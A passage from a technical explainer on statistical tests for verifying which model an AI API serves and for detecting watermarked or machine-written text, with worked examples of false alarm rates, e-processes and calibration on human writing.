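and a permutation test gives the p-value. The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The statistic was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost 0.14 dollars with log-probabilities and 146 dollars with Model Equality Testing.

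They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They compared each run of 24 readings with the next, and flagged a change if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They used this rule instead of p-values. With a test at the 0.05 level, the roughly 375,000 hourly checks would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. Log-probabilities can also drift with server load and hardware, so readings from different days may not be exchangeable. The rule based on standard deviations filters out most of this noise, but its false alarm rate is unknown.

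No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One flag at another provider, Chutes, probably reflected a superficial change, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

An auditor needs new data to confirm a suspected change, because the readings that prompted the suspicion were selected for being extreme. If the auditor saved answers before the suspected date, they can run Model Equality Testing on new prompts to compare those answers with the service's current ones. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can also run 4-bit and 8-bit versions locally and check which one the new answers resemble.

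Other endpoints can serve as controls. If all of a provider's models shifted in the same hour, new hardware or software is a more likely cause than a new model. If every provider's models shifted at once, the auditor should suspect their own software.

### Few tokens and no log-probabilities

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. They use border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens almost tie as the most likely answer. If the first token's raw score exceeds the second's by $g$, and all other tokens are negligible, the first token's probability at temperature $T$ is

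$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens' scores are tied, so that $p = 0.5$, and an update raises the first score by 0.01. At $T = 1$, the probability rises to 0.5025, and the auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the change. At $T = 0.001$, it rises to 0.99995. If one token was clearly ahead before the update, a low temperature hides small changes instead.

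In theory, two tokens should almost never tie exactly for the highest score. In practice, limited numerical precision rounds nearby scores to the same value, and small fluctuations in the computation then determine which token is chosen. The auditor can find border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get different answers. About three quarters of the 131 endpoints tested yielded at least one.

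The auditor collects reference answers to each border input and later compares new answers with them. The simplest rule is to reject if a token appears in one set but not the other. If $k$ tokens are equally likely, and the sets contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tokens, 50 reference answers and six new ones, the bound is about 3%. With three new answers it is 25%, because three tosses of a fair coin all give the same result a quarter of the time. The bound fails if the tokens are not equally likely. A token with a probability of 10% will almost certainly appear among 50 reference answers, but it will be absent from six new answers 53% of the time.

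In their experiments, the researchers replaced this rule with the average difference between the old and new token frequencies, because they needed a threshold they could vary to compare their method with others. They then monitored live endpoints, each day collecting three new answers to each of five border inputs. They reported a change only if the average difference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Like log-probability tracking, this rule has no stated false alarm rate.

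A 23-day study found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these findings has direct support in a public changelog, which shows that Together AI redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026. This is better evidence than the earlier study obtained for any of its 37 flags. In a larger benchmark of altered models, hourly checks costing $2.20 a year ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 88% at $67 a year.

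### A known random seed

The tests so far have to allow for the provider's random draws or, for border inputs, random fluctuations in the computation. If the provider reveals its random seed, the number from which its software generates the draws, an auditor with a copy of the model can repeat them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a test that uses the revealed seed in *DiFR*.

Many serving programs add random noise $g_i$ to the raw score $\ell_i$ of each token and choose the token with the largest value of $\ell_i + T g_i$. With the right kind of noise, known as Gumbel noise, this gives every token its correct probability at temperature $T$. The seed determines the noise, so the auditor can work out which token $\hat t$ should have won. If the service returned $t^*$, the margin is

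$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and noise of 0.3 and 1.2, with $T = 1$. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the service should return the second token. If it returns the first, the margin is 0.4. The auditor needs the seed to notice this discrepancy, because the first token has a 62% chance of being drawn and would otherwise look normal. Rounding differences can explain a flipped near tie but rarely a large margin, so the auditor averages the margins over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the result with honest runs.

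In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test separated 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Model Equality Testing used 12,500 tokens from each side and had less power, although the experiments covered different models. The seed also leaves a dishonest provider little room to choose among plausible answers and exposes errors in sampling, such as a wrong temperature.

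This method requires the provider's cooperation unless the temperature is 0. At that temperature, sampling uses no noise, so the auditor needs no seed, but the check covers only the most likely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a variant that needs only two tokens, but the provider has to send compressed copies of the model's internal activations. These copies contain no evidence of how the tokens were sampled.

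### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send only a fraction $q$ of its requests to another model, perhaps at busy times or by mistake. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note. If $P$ is the advertised model's distribution and $R$ the substitute's, the service's distribution is

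$$Q = (1-q)P + qR$$

If an API sends only a fraction $q$ of requests to a different model, any average differs from the reference by $q$ times as much as under full substitution. The required sample grows roughly as $1/q^2$, so it is about 39 times as large at $q = 0.16$ and 100 times as large at $q = 0.1$. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by a factor of $q^2$.

In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 15% took 680 answers per group. If only a tenth of the requests go to the model that refuses 15% of the time, the overall rate is 10.5%, and the auditor needs about 58,000 answers per group, or 85 times as many. Detecting a difference one-tenth as large would take 100 times as many answers if the variance stayed the same, but here the variance is slightly smaller.

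Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, show when an auditor can do better. Their method, IRIS, asks the service for random digits or strings, because different models produce different biases when they try to be random. A classifier scores how untypical each answer is of the advertised model, and an answer above a threshold counts as a "tell". If the substitute produces tells at a rate $s$ and the advertised model almost never does, a single tell is strong evidence. To keep the chance of missing the substitution at or below $\delta$, the auditor needs

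$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q\,s}$$

requests. With $s = 0.5$, $q = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 60. Halving $q$ only doubles the number. However, to keep the false alarm rate below 0.05, the advertised model's own rate of tells must be at most 0.05/60, or one in 1,200. By the $3/n$ bound for clean results, it takes about 3,600 reference answers without a single tell to establish this. A known seed offers a similar advantage, because an auditor who can check a long answer on its own doesn't have to average it with honest ones.

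IRIS fixes the number of requests and the thresholds before the audit starts. The auditor first collects labelled answers from the advertised model and possible substitutes, and uses them to estimate how many requests will give the desired power. They then send the suspect service exactly that many requests, so early stopping cannot inflate the false alarm rate. An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs a test based on betting instead.

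In a simulated audit of 17 models, a test using 80 requests detected a 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.017. The test controls false alarms more reliably than waiting for a single telltale answer, but the number of requests it needs grows as $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the fraction substituted. The power figure covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of advertised model and substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin excluded the other 54 as "low-margin", either because the two models were close relatives or because the advertised model's answers were not distinctive. If the test had detected none of these, its average power across all 272 pairs would have been 0.68. IRIS returns a yes-or-no flag, so for a low-margin pair the auditor should report the absence of a flag as indeterminate, not as a pass.

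### Harmless differences

IRIS also flagged as different 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in quantisation and low-level software. A customer might reasonably object to undisclosed quantisation but not to a different processor, and a rejection alone doesn't show which one caused it.

Computers round their results after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When a server runs a language model, the order depends on the processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in a token's score can change which token is chosen, and all later tokens depend on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one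 prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers.

The null hypothesis of identical distributions is slightly false for almost any two deployments, so a test with a large enough sample will reject it. Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of Nvidia processor. At a significance level of 0.05, the MMD test rejected in 14% of trials for Llama and Mistral and 8% for Gemma. The rank-based test rejected in 9% of trials for Llama and 6% for Mistral and Gemma.

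Formatting can matter even more. One service left out the space at the start of every answer from Mistral. The Hamming kernel compares answers position by position, so the missing space misaligned the answers and the MMD test rejected in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test rejected in 21% of trials. Gao and colleagues had to match the hidden text that providers add to each prompt, because the default version for Llama 3.1 includes the current date and the providers' version did not.

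An auditor can widen the null hypothesis to include every deployment they would accept. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and rejected only if separate tests against the two both gave p-values below the significance level, alpha. If the service runs one of these versions, the test against that version rejects with probability at most alpha, so both tests reject with probability at most alpha. Widening the null hypothesis reduces power. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using correctly configured runs on several types of processor, and for one model the variation between processors made a temperature of 1.1 hard to distinguish from 1.0.

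Before testing a provider, the auditor should run the same test on two deployments they trust to serve the same model. If the test rejects far more often than its significance level allows, a rejection when testing the provider is weak evidence that the provider has substituted a different model.

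## Testing a text for a watermark

A watermark test needs one text and a secret key, whereas the tests for identifying a service's model need many answers from the service. The provider uses the key to steer its model's choice of tokens, which makes the text statistically dependent on the key. The detector checks for that dependence.

### Why the null distribution is known

A watermark test can treat the text as fixed because the randomness comes from the key, whereas most tests treat the data as random and need assumptions about how the data arose. At each position, the detector feeds the key and the preceding few tokens into a pseudorandom function. The function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the writer had no access to the key or to text generated with it, these outputs are unrelated to the writer's choice of words.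 This holds whether the writer is a novelist, a student writing in a second language or another company's model.

The null hypothesis is that the text and the watermark key are independent, whoever wrote the text. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) explain in *GaussMark* that a narrower null hypothesis, that the provider's unwatermarked model wrote the text, would be dangerous because the test could flag people simply for writing differently from that model.

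Their own scheme shows how the key supplies the null distribution. The provider adds a little Gaussian noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to some of the model's weights, and this noise is the key. The detector then calculates the gradient $g$ of the text's log-probability, which is the direction in which a change to those weights would make the text more likely. The test statistic measures how far the noise points in that direction:

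$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot g}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert}$$

Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so $\psi$ has a standard normal distribution for any text that is independent of the noise. Text from the altered model tends to give a larger $\psi$.

A rejection means the text depends on the key. It doesn't mean the person who submitted the text used the model, since they may have quoted someone who did. If the test doesn't reject, another company's model may still have written the text. A model trained on watermarked text can also pick up traces of the watermark, which helps test whether one model derives from another.

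### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) describe two versions of it in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*. Before each token, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The "hard" version allows only green tokens, which can damage the text badly. If a name's second half is on the red list, for example, the model can't finish the name. The "soft" version multiplies the probability of every green token by $e^\delta$ and rescales. If the green tokens had a total probability of $P_G$, they now have

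$$Q_G = \frac{e^{\delta} P_G}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1) P_G}$$

With $\delta = 2$, a total green-token probability of 50% rises to 88%. The boost has much less effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If one token has a probability of 99% and the remaining 1% is split evenly between the green and red lists, that token is green half the time, and the average chance of a green token is only about 52%.

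The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If each list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the text is independent of the key, each of the $T$ tokens is green with probability $\gamma$. The number of green tokens, $g$, then has a mean of $\gamma T$ and a variance of $T\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which gives the test statistic

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T \gamma (1 - \gamma)}}$$

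Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and $\gamma = 0.5$. Then $z = 30/7.07 = 4.24$, and the normal distribution gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.000013.

Because the null distribution is known, the detector can use a very low significance level. A university that tests 10,000 essays by students who never used the model would expect 100 false alarms at a level of 0.01, but only 0.1 at a level of 0.00001. The lower level requires longer texts. At that level, a text needs about 200 tokens for an even chance of detection if the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%, and about 1,800 if it raises the share only to 55%.

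### The Gumbel-max watermark

Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that leaves the probability of each token unchanged. It uses the same sampling method as the known-seed test of a service, with a secret key in place of the revealed seed. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that OpenAI has implemented the watermark internally.

At each step, the pseudorandom function gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model assigns the token a probability of $p_v$, the program picks the token with the largest value of

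$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and "snow" a probability of 0.3, and the tokens' numbers are 0.6 and 0.9. The values are $0.6^{1/0.7} = 0.48$ and $0.9^{1/0.3} = 0.70$, so the program picks "snow". Averaged over all possible keys, the program picks "snow" exactly 30% of the time, but when it does, the token's number tends to be high.

The detector looks up the number $R_t$ for each token in the text and calculates

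$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

If the text is independent of the key, each $R_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so each term has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Their sum has a Gamma($T$, 1) distribution, with a mean of $T$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}$. A score of 260 for 200 tokens is 60/14.1 = 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, the same as in the green-list example. The p-value is about 0.00005, which the normal approximation would understate by a factor of about four because the gamma distribution has a heavier upper tail.

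#### How predictable text weakens the signal

If the model is certain of the next token, the program picks it whatever its number is, and the choice reveals nothing about the key. Entropy measures this uncertainty. A choice between three equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1.1 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and a choice between tokens with probabilities of 98% and 2% has an entropy of about 0.1 nats. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a lower bound on the expected score of watermarked text with total entropy $H$:

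$$\mathbb{E}[S] \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right) H$$

The factor in brackets is about 0.645. For 200 tokens at 1 nat each, the expected excess is at least 129, or about 9 standard deviations under the null hypothesis. At 0.1 nats each, the bound is 0.9 standard deviations. The table gives the bound in standard deviations for other lengths.

| Entropy per token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
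|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.1 | 20.4 | 45.6 |
| 0.5 nats | 4.6 | 10.2 | 22.8 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The true excess may be larger. If every choice is between tokens with probabilities of 98% and 2%, the excess is about 1.2 standard deviations over 200 tokens, which is still far too small to detect reliably. The signal is therefore weak in computer code, standard legal wording and other text that the model can easily predict.

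The detector can give more weight to positions where the model was probably uncertain. Sander and colleagues estimate the entropy at each position with a second, smaller model. The weights depend on the text but not on the key, so the terms are still independent under the null hypothesis. The weighted sum no longer has an exact gamma distribution, so the researchers approximate it using a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. In an experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, weighting by a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model lowered the median p-value from about $10^{-4.8}$ to $10^{-6.2}$. Weighting by the full model lowered it to $10^{-8.2}$, but took much more memory and nearly twice as long.

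#### TextSeal's second key

With a fixed key, Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the model can get stuck repeating a phrase. TextSeal therefore uses two keys and chooses between them at random for each token, picking the second 10% of the time by default. The text doesn't show which key was used for a given token, so the detector calculates a score for each key and adds the two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

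To check the false alarm rate, Sander and colleagues ran the detector on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured rate matched the nominal one down to about 0.0001. A million passages are too few to check much smaller levels, since at 0.000001 they would produce only about one false alarm. Trust in a p-value of $10^{-8}$ therefore depends on the theory.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short answers. In a test with another model and five languages, the answers averaged about 150 tokens, and TextSeal detected the watermark in 63.3% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

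The researchers also used an equivalence test to check that readers liked watermarked answers about as much as ordinary ones. In 6,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and the rest were ties. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, well within the researchers' chosen margin of 5 points. That margin was generous because, with so many ties, it would have allowed a preference of about 62% to 38% among the decided cases, but the interval rules out a preference that large. When tested separately, the Arabic comparisons narrowly failed the equivalence test.

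### Choosing the score

Aaronson's score is only one option for Gumbel-max. Since each $R_t$ is uniform under the null hypothesis, the detector can add up $h(R_t)$ over the tokens for any function $h$ and work out the null distribution of the total. The choice of $h$ affects the power of the test but not its false alarm rate.

By a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of one fully specified distribution against another uses their likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. To calculate it here, the detector would need the model's probabilities for every token, and these depend on a prompt that the detector usually hasn't seen. Li and colleagues therefore base the test on a pivot, a quantity whose null distribution doesn't depend on those unknown probabilities. For Gumbel-max, the pivot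 is $R_t$. It has a density of 1 under the null hypothesis, and under the watermark its density is

$$f(r) = \sum_{v} r^{1/p_v - 1}$$

The power still depends on the unknown probabilities. Li and colleagues assume only that no token has a probability above $1 - \Delta$, and they look for the score that does best against the least favourable distribution, the one that makes the watermark hardest to detect. This distribution is as close to certainty as the assumption allows. It gives a probability of $1-\Delta$ to as many tokens as possible and the remainder to one more. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the optimal score is the logarithm of the density:

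$$h(r) = \ln\left(r^{1/9} + r^{9}\right)$$

A single token can add at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to this score. Aaronson's score has no such limit, and a token with $R_t = 0.99$ adds 4.6.

This score optimises the worst-case rate at which missed detections become rarer as the text gets longer. By this measure it beats both Aaronson's score and another common choice, $\ln r$. Of those two, Aaronson's score is better if the limit on the top token's probability is above about 0.82, and $\ln r$ is better below that. In a sample of 4,997 tokens from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the top token's probability was above 0.82 for 57%. It was above 0.999 for about 19%, and those tokens carry almost no signal under any score.

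The detector has to choose $\Delta$ in advance, and a poor choice reduces the power. Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, avoids choosing a single value by averaging over many. A prior distribution $\pi$ gives a weight to each combination $\theta$ of $\Delta$ and a pattern for dividing the remaining probability among the other tokens. If $f_\theta$ is the density of $R_t$ for that combination, the test statistic is

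$$B_n = \int \pi(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{n} f_\theta(R_t)\, d\theta$$

$B_n$ has no denominator because the null density is 1. If a text's likelihood ratio is 30 under one combination and 2 under another, and the prior gives them equal weight, then $B_n = 16$. This test maximises power averaged over the prior at a fixed level. It may do worse than Li and colleagues' score in the worst case, and its advantage depends on how well the prior matches real text.

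In Ma's simulations, the miss rate of one such average was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of the best rule tested. For a simpler average, which always spread the remaining probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, the largest gap was 9.6 points. On text from two real models, the new average separated watermarked from unwatermarked text better than the simpler one in all eight comparisons where there was room for improvement, but the best existing score generally did better than the new average.

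### Repeated contexts

The pseudorandom numbers depend on the preceding tokens, so a repeated phrase gets the same numbers each time. Suppose a human author uses a slogan ten times and one of its tokens happens to have $R_t = 0.99$. That token adds 46 to the Gumbel-max score instead of 4.6, although the repeats contain no new evidence. Counting each combination of context and token only once fixes this, and Sander and colleagues do so for all the watermarks they compare.

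*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses the same remedy. A detector normally has to divide the text into the same tokens as the model that generated it, but a reader who receives an unknown text can't tell which division to use. The word "watermark", for example, is one token for Qwen2.5 and three for TinyLlama. ByteMark avoids this problem by assigning pseudorandom numbers to bytes, the units in which computers store text, because a text's bytes are the same for every model. During generation, it averages the numbers for the bytes in each candidate token and boosts the tokens with the highest averages.

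If $\bar u$ is the average over the $m$ distinct combinations of context and byte in a text, the test statistic is

$$z = \sqrt{12m}\left(\bar u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 1,000 distinct combinations and an average of 0.54, $z$ is about 4.4. Under the null hypothesis, $m\bar u$ is a sum of $m$ independent uniform numbers, and the exact distribution of this sum is known for any $m$.

Counting each combination once doesn't remove the dependence between different texts. Wang and Li's guarantee concerns one fixed text and a randomly chosen key, whereas a real detector applies one key to millions of texts. Many of these contain the same common words, which get the same numbers every time. If such words account for a fifth of the variance of $z$ and happen to score one standard deviation too high under the chosen key, $z$ will exceed 2 in about 4.1% of human texts, instead of the nominal 2.3%.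 Another key might give a rate that is too low. A provider should therefore test its actual key on a large collection of human text in each language before using it. Wang and Li set the thresholds in their experiments from human text rather than from theory.

### Checking after every token

An auditor who tests text as a model generates it may want to stop as soon as the evidence of a watermark is strong enough. Recalculating the p-value after every token would inflate the false alarm rate, so the test needs an e-process.

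Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026) give a simple one for Gumbel-max in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*. If $S_t$ is Aaronson's score after $t$ tokens, the evidence is

$$M_t = (1 - \lambda)^t e^{\lambda S_t}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that plays the role of the stake. The average of $e^{\lambda s}$ over an exponential variable $s$ with a mean of 1 is $1/(1-\lambda)$, so under the null hypothesis each new token multiplies the evidence by a factor that averages 1. The detector reports a watermark when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. It needs to store only the current value of $M_t$, not the earlier scores.

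For the text with 200 tokens and a score of 260, $\lambda = 0.2$ gives a final value of about 1,600, well above the 20 needed at a level of 0.05. If the score rises steadily at 1.3 per token, the value passes 20 after about 80 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the final value would be only 0.0002, because that stake is much too high for such a weak signal. Luo and colleagues therefore also describe versions that estimate $\lambda$ from earlier tokens or average over several values. Ma's $B_n$ is also an e-process if the detector can calculate it exactly, but Ma does not claim this guarantee for the numerical approximation used in practice.

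Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, prove a limit on how fast the evidence can grow. For any watermark that preserves the token probabilities, the expected increase in log evidence from each token is at most that token's entropy. Rejecting at the 0.05 level requires evidence of 20, an increase of $\ln 20 \approx 3$ in log evidence. At an entropy of 0.1 nats per token, this takes at least 30 tokens on average, and rejecting at the 0.00001 level takes at least 115. Practical tests need more tokens, because a detector can reach the limit only if it knows the model's probabilities.

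The threshold of $1/\alpha$ is often higher than necessary because it has to work for every e-process and for texts of any length. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, lower it for texts up to a fixed maximum length. The detector simulates the e-process many times under the null hypothesis and records the maximum of each run. With 999 runs and a level of 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest maximum. The simulation is easy for Gumbel-max because the detector only has to draw uniform random numbers. But the guarantee is lost if the detector keeps monitoring beyond the chosen length.

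### Documents that are only partly watermarked

People often paste a few generated paragraphs into their own document, and the rest of the document dilutes the signal. Suppose a passage of 400 watermarked tokens has a Gumbel-max score of 520. Tested alone, the passage scores 6 standard deviations above the mean of 400 expected without a watermark, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. In a document of 12,000 tokens, the same excess of 120 is only 1.1 standard deviations, and the p-value is about 0.14.

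A detector can search for the passage, but it has to correct for the number of places it looks. TextSeal examines windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each overlapping the next by half. A document of 12,000 tokens has about 960 such windows. TextSeal also tests the whole document and combinations of windows, and takes the best of the three results, which adds a factor of 3. If one window matches the passage exactly, its corrected p-value is $2 \times 10^{-8} \times 960 \times 3$, or about 0.00005, so correcting for the search weakens the evidence far less than diluting the passage with the rest of the document does.

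Sander and colleagues inserted 400 watermarked tokens into Wikipedia text. Beyond about 4,000 tokens, a test of the whole document no longer reached significance at the 0.01 level, but a search for watermarked passages within the document still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the search also detected the watermark when the researchers split the watermarked text into two or three pieces. With five pieces of 80 tokens each, the evidence in each piece was often too weak to remain significant after the correction for multiple tests.

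A significant result for the document doesn't show exactly which words the model wrote. After TextSeal finds a watermark, it marks individual passages using a moving average of the scores, without correcting for the search. Its stated false alarm rate applies to the document, not to the marked passages.

Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization*, control the errors in the marking itself. They limit the expected share of marked tokens that are false alarms. Their method divides the document into blocks, calculates an e-value (the value of an e-process when it stops) for each block and sorts the blocks from the largest e-value to the smallest. If the document has $N$ tokens and the first $i$ blocks contain $C_i$ of them, the method finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th e-value is at least

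$$\frac{N}{\alpha\, C_i}$$

and marks the first $i$ blocks. For ten blocks of 100 tokens and a level of 0.05, the first four thresholds are 200, 100, 67 and 50. The thresholds keep falling, to 20 for the tenth block. If the four largest e-values are 500, 120, 70 and 30, and the rest are below 20, the method marks three blocks. The guarantee holds even if the blocks depend on one another, but it requires a valid e-value for every block that counts as unwatermarked. This is hardest to ensure if the definition of "unwatermarked" allows a block to contain a few watermarked tokens.

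The method also saves computation by scoring a few tokens in every block, then concentrating on the promising blocks. In one experiment, it found 90% of the watermarked text by scoring 23% of the tokens, while an earlier method had to score about 90% of the tokens.

*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, by Li, Liu and Li (2025), presents a method for finding the boundaries between human and watermarked passages. The method slides a short window along the text and calculates a rank p-value at each position by comparing the score under the real key with scores under randomly drawn keys. The p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in human passages and cluster near 0 in watermarked ones, so a sudden change in their distribution suggests a boundary. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so a run of low p-values is weaker evidence than the same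 number of independent ones.

### Edited text

Editing one token can spoil several scores, because the token is also part of the context used to score later tokens. If the pseudorandom function uses the previous three tokens, a score is preserved only if its token and the three before it are unchanged. Replacing a random 10% of the tokens leaves $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the scores intact, so the text would have to be about 2.3 times as long to give the same excess in standard deviations. Replacing 20% leaves 41% intact, and the text would have to be about 6 times as long. A shorter context would limit the damage but make repeated contexts more common.

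After heavy editing, only a few of a text's many tokens may still carry the watermark signal. Xie and colleagues study how to detect it in this case, for a version of the green-list watermark that preserves the token probabilities. For each token, the program draws a pseudorandom number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. It picks a green token if $\zeta$ is at most $P_G$, the total probability of the green tokens, and a red token otherwise. The $\zeta$ for a green token therefore never exceeds $P_G$ in watermarked text, but can take any value up to 1 in other text.

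Suppose a text has 10,000 green tokens, $P_G$ is 0.99 for each, and 40% of them still carry the signal after editing. A test based on the sum of the $\zeta$ values would probably miss the watermark, since the sum falls by only about 20 and has a standard deviation of 29. But only about 60 values should exceed 0.99, which is 4 standard deviations below the 100 or so expected without a watermark. $P_G$ isn't available to the detector, so this cut-off can't be chosen in advance. Higher criticism tries many cut-offs and takes the largest standardised difference from the expected count.

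Xie and colleagues also work out when any test can succeed in the limit of very long texts. If the share of tokens that still carry the signal shrinks as $n^{-a}$ and the probability of the red list as $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the length of the text, then the gap in the example, measured in standard deviations, is proportional to $n^{(1-2a-b)/2}$. Higher criticism therefore succeeds if $2a + b < 1$, and no test can succeed if $2a + b > 1$. The paper's introduction swaps the exponents in the first condition, which doesn't fit its model. The sum needs a stronger signal, with $a + b < 1/2$, but in simulations and experiments with language models, the researchers found it more robust, especially for short texts.

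Someone can often remove a watermark by rewriting enough of a text, so a high p-value is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

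## Judging text that carries no watermark

A watermark detector's null distribution comes from the key and is the same no matter who wrote the text. Most text carries no watermark, so the auditor has to test the null hypothesis that a human wrote it. This requires estimating the distribution of human writing from samples, because no formula gives it and it varies by writer, genre, language and year. The false alarm rate therefore holds only for people who write like those in the samples.

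### Scoring a single text

The oldest detectors measure how predictable a text is. Models mostly pick tokens that they rate as likely, while people more often write something a model wouldn't expect. The auditor runs the text through a reference model and averages the log-probabilities of its $T$ tokens. Detectors usually convert this average to perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

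Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 4.6, so on average they were as hard to predict as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text.

*AEyeDE* (2026) describes several refinements. Some detectors use each token's rank among the candidates instead of its probability. Others check whether small changes to the wording make the text less likely, which tends to happen with machine-written text because the model has already chosen likely wording. All these scores work best when the reference model is the one that wrote the text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that many commercial models have secret weights, so the auditor often has to substitute another model, which makes detection less reliable. Newer detectors such as Pangram, a commercial service,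 use a classifier trained on human and machine text.

None of these scores is a p-value. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks whether a detector's score of "98% AI-generated" for an essay is the probability that a model wrote the essay, the probability that the student used a model at some point, or the share of the text that looks generated.

### Calibrating the threshold on human text

An auditor can turn any score into a p-value by ranking the suspect text among texts that people are known to have written. If four of 999 human essays score as at least as machine-like as the suspect essay, the rank p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005.

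At a level of 0.01, the auditor would flag any essay that scores above the tenth-highest of the 999. The false alarm rate is 1% on average over possible calibration samples, but for one sample it could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

The calculation assumes that the suspect essay, if a human wrote it, is exchangeable with the calibration essays. Suppose human scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a 1% false alarm rate. If another group of writers scores one standard deviation higher on average, the detector will flag about 9% of the essays they wrote themselves, rising to 37% if they score two standard deviations higher.

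In 2023, researchers ran seven early detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. Schnell reports that the average false alarm rate was 61.3% and that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026). The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, probably because a limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false alarm rate fell to 11.6%.

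The early detectors were also easy to evade. When ChatGPT rewrote its own college admissions essays in more literary language, the best detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy.

### What recent detectors achieve

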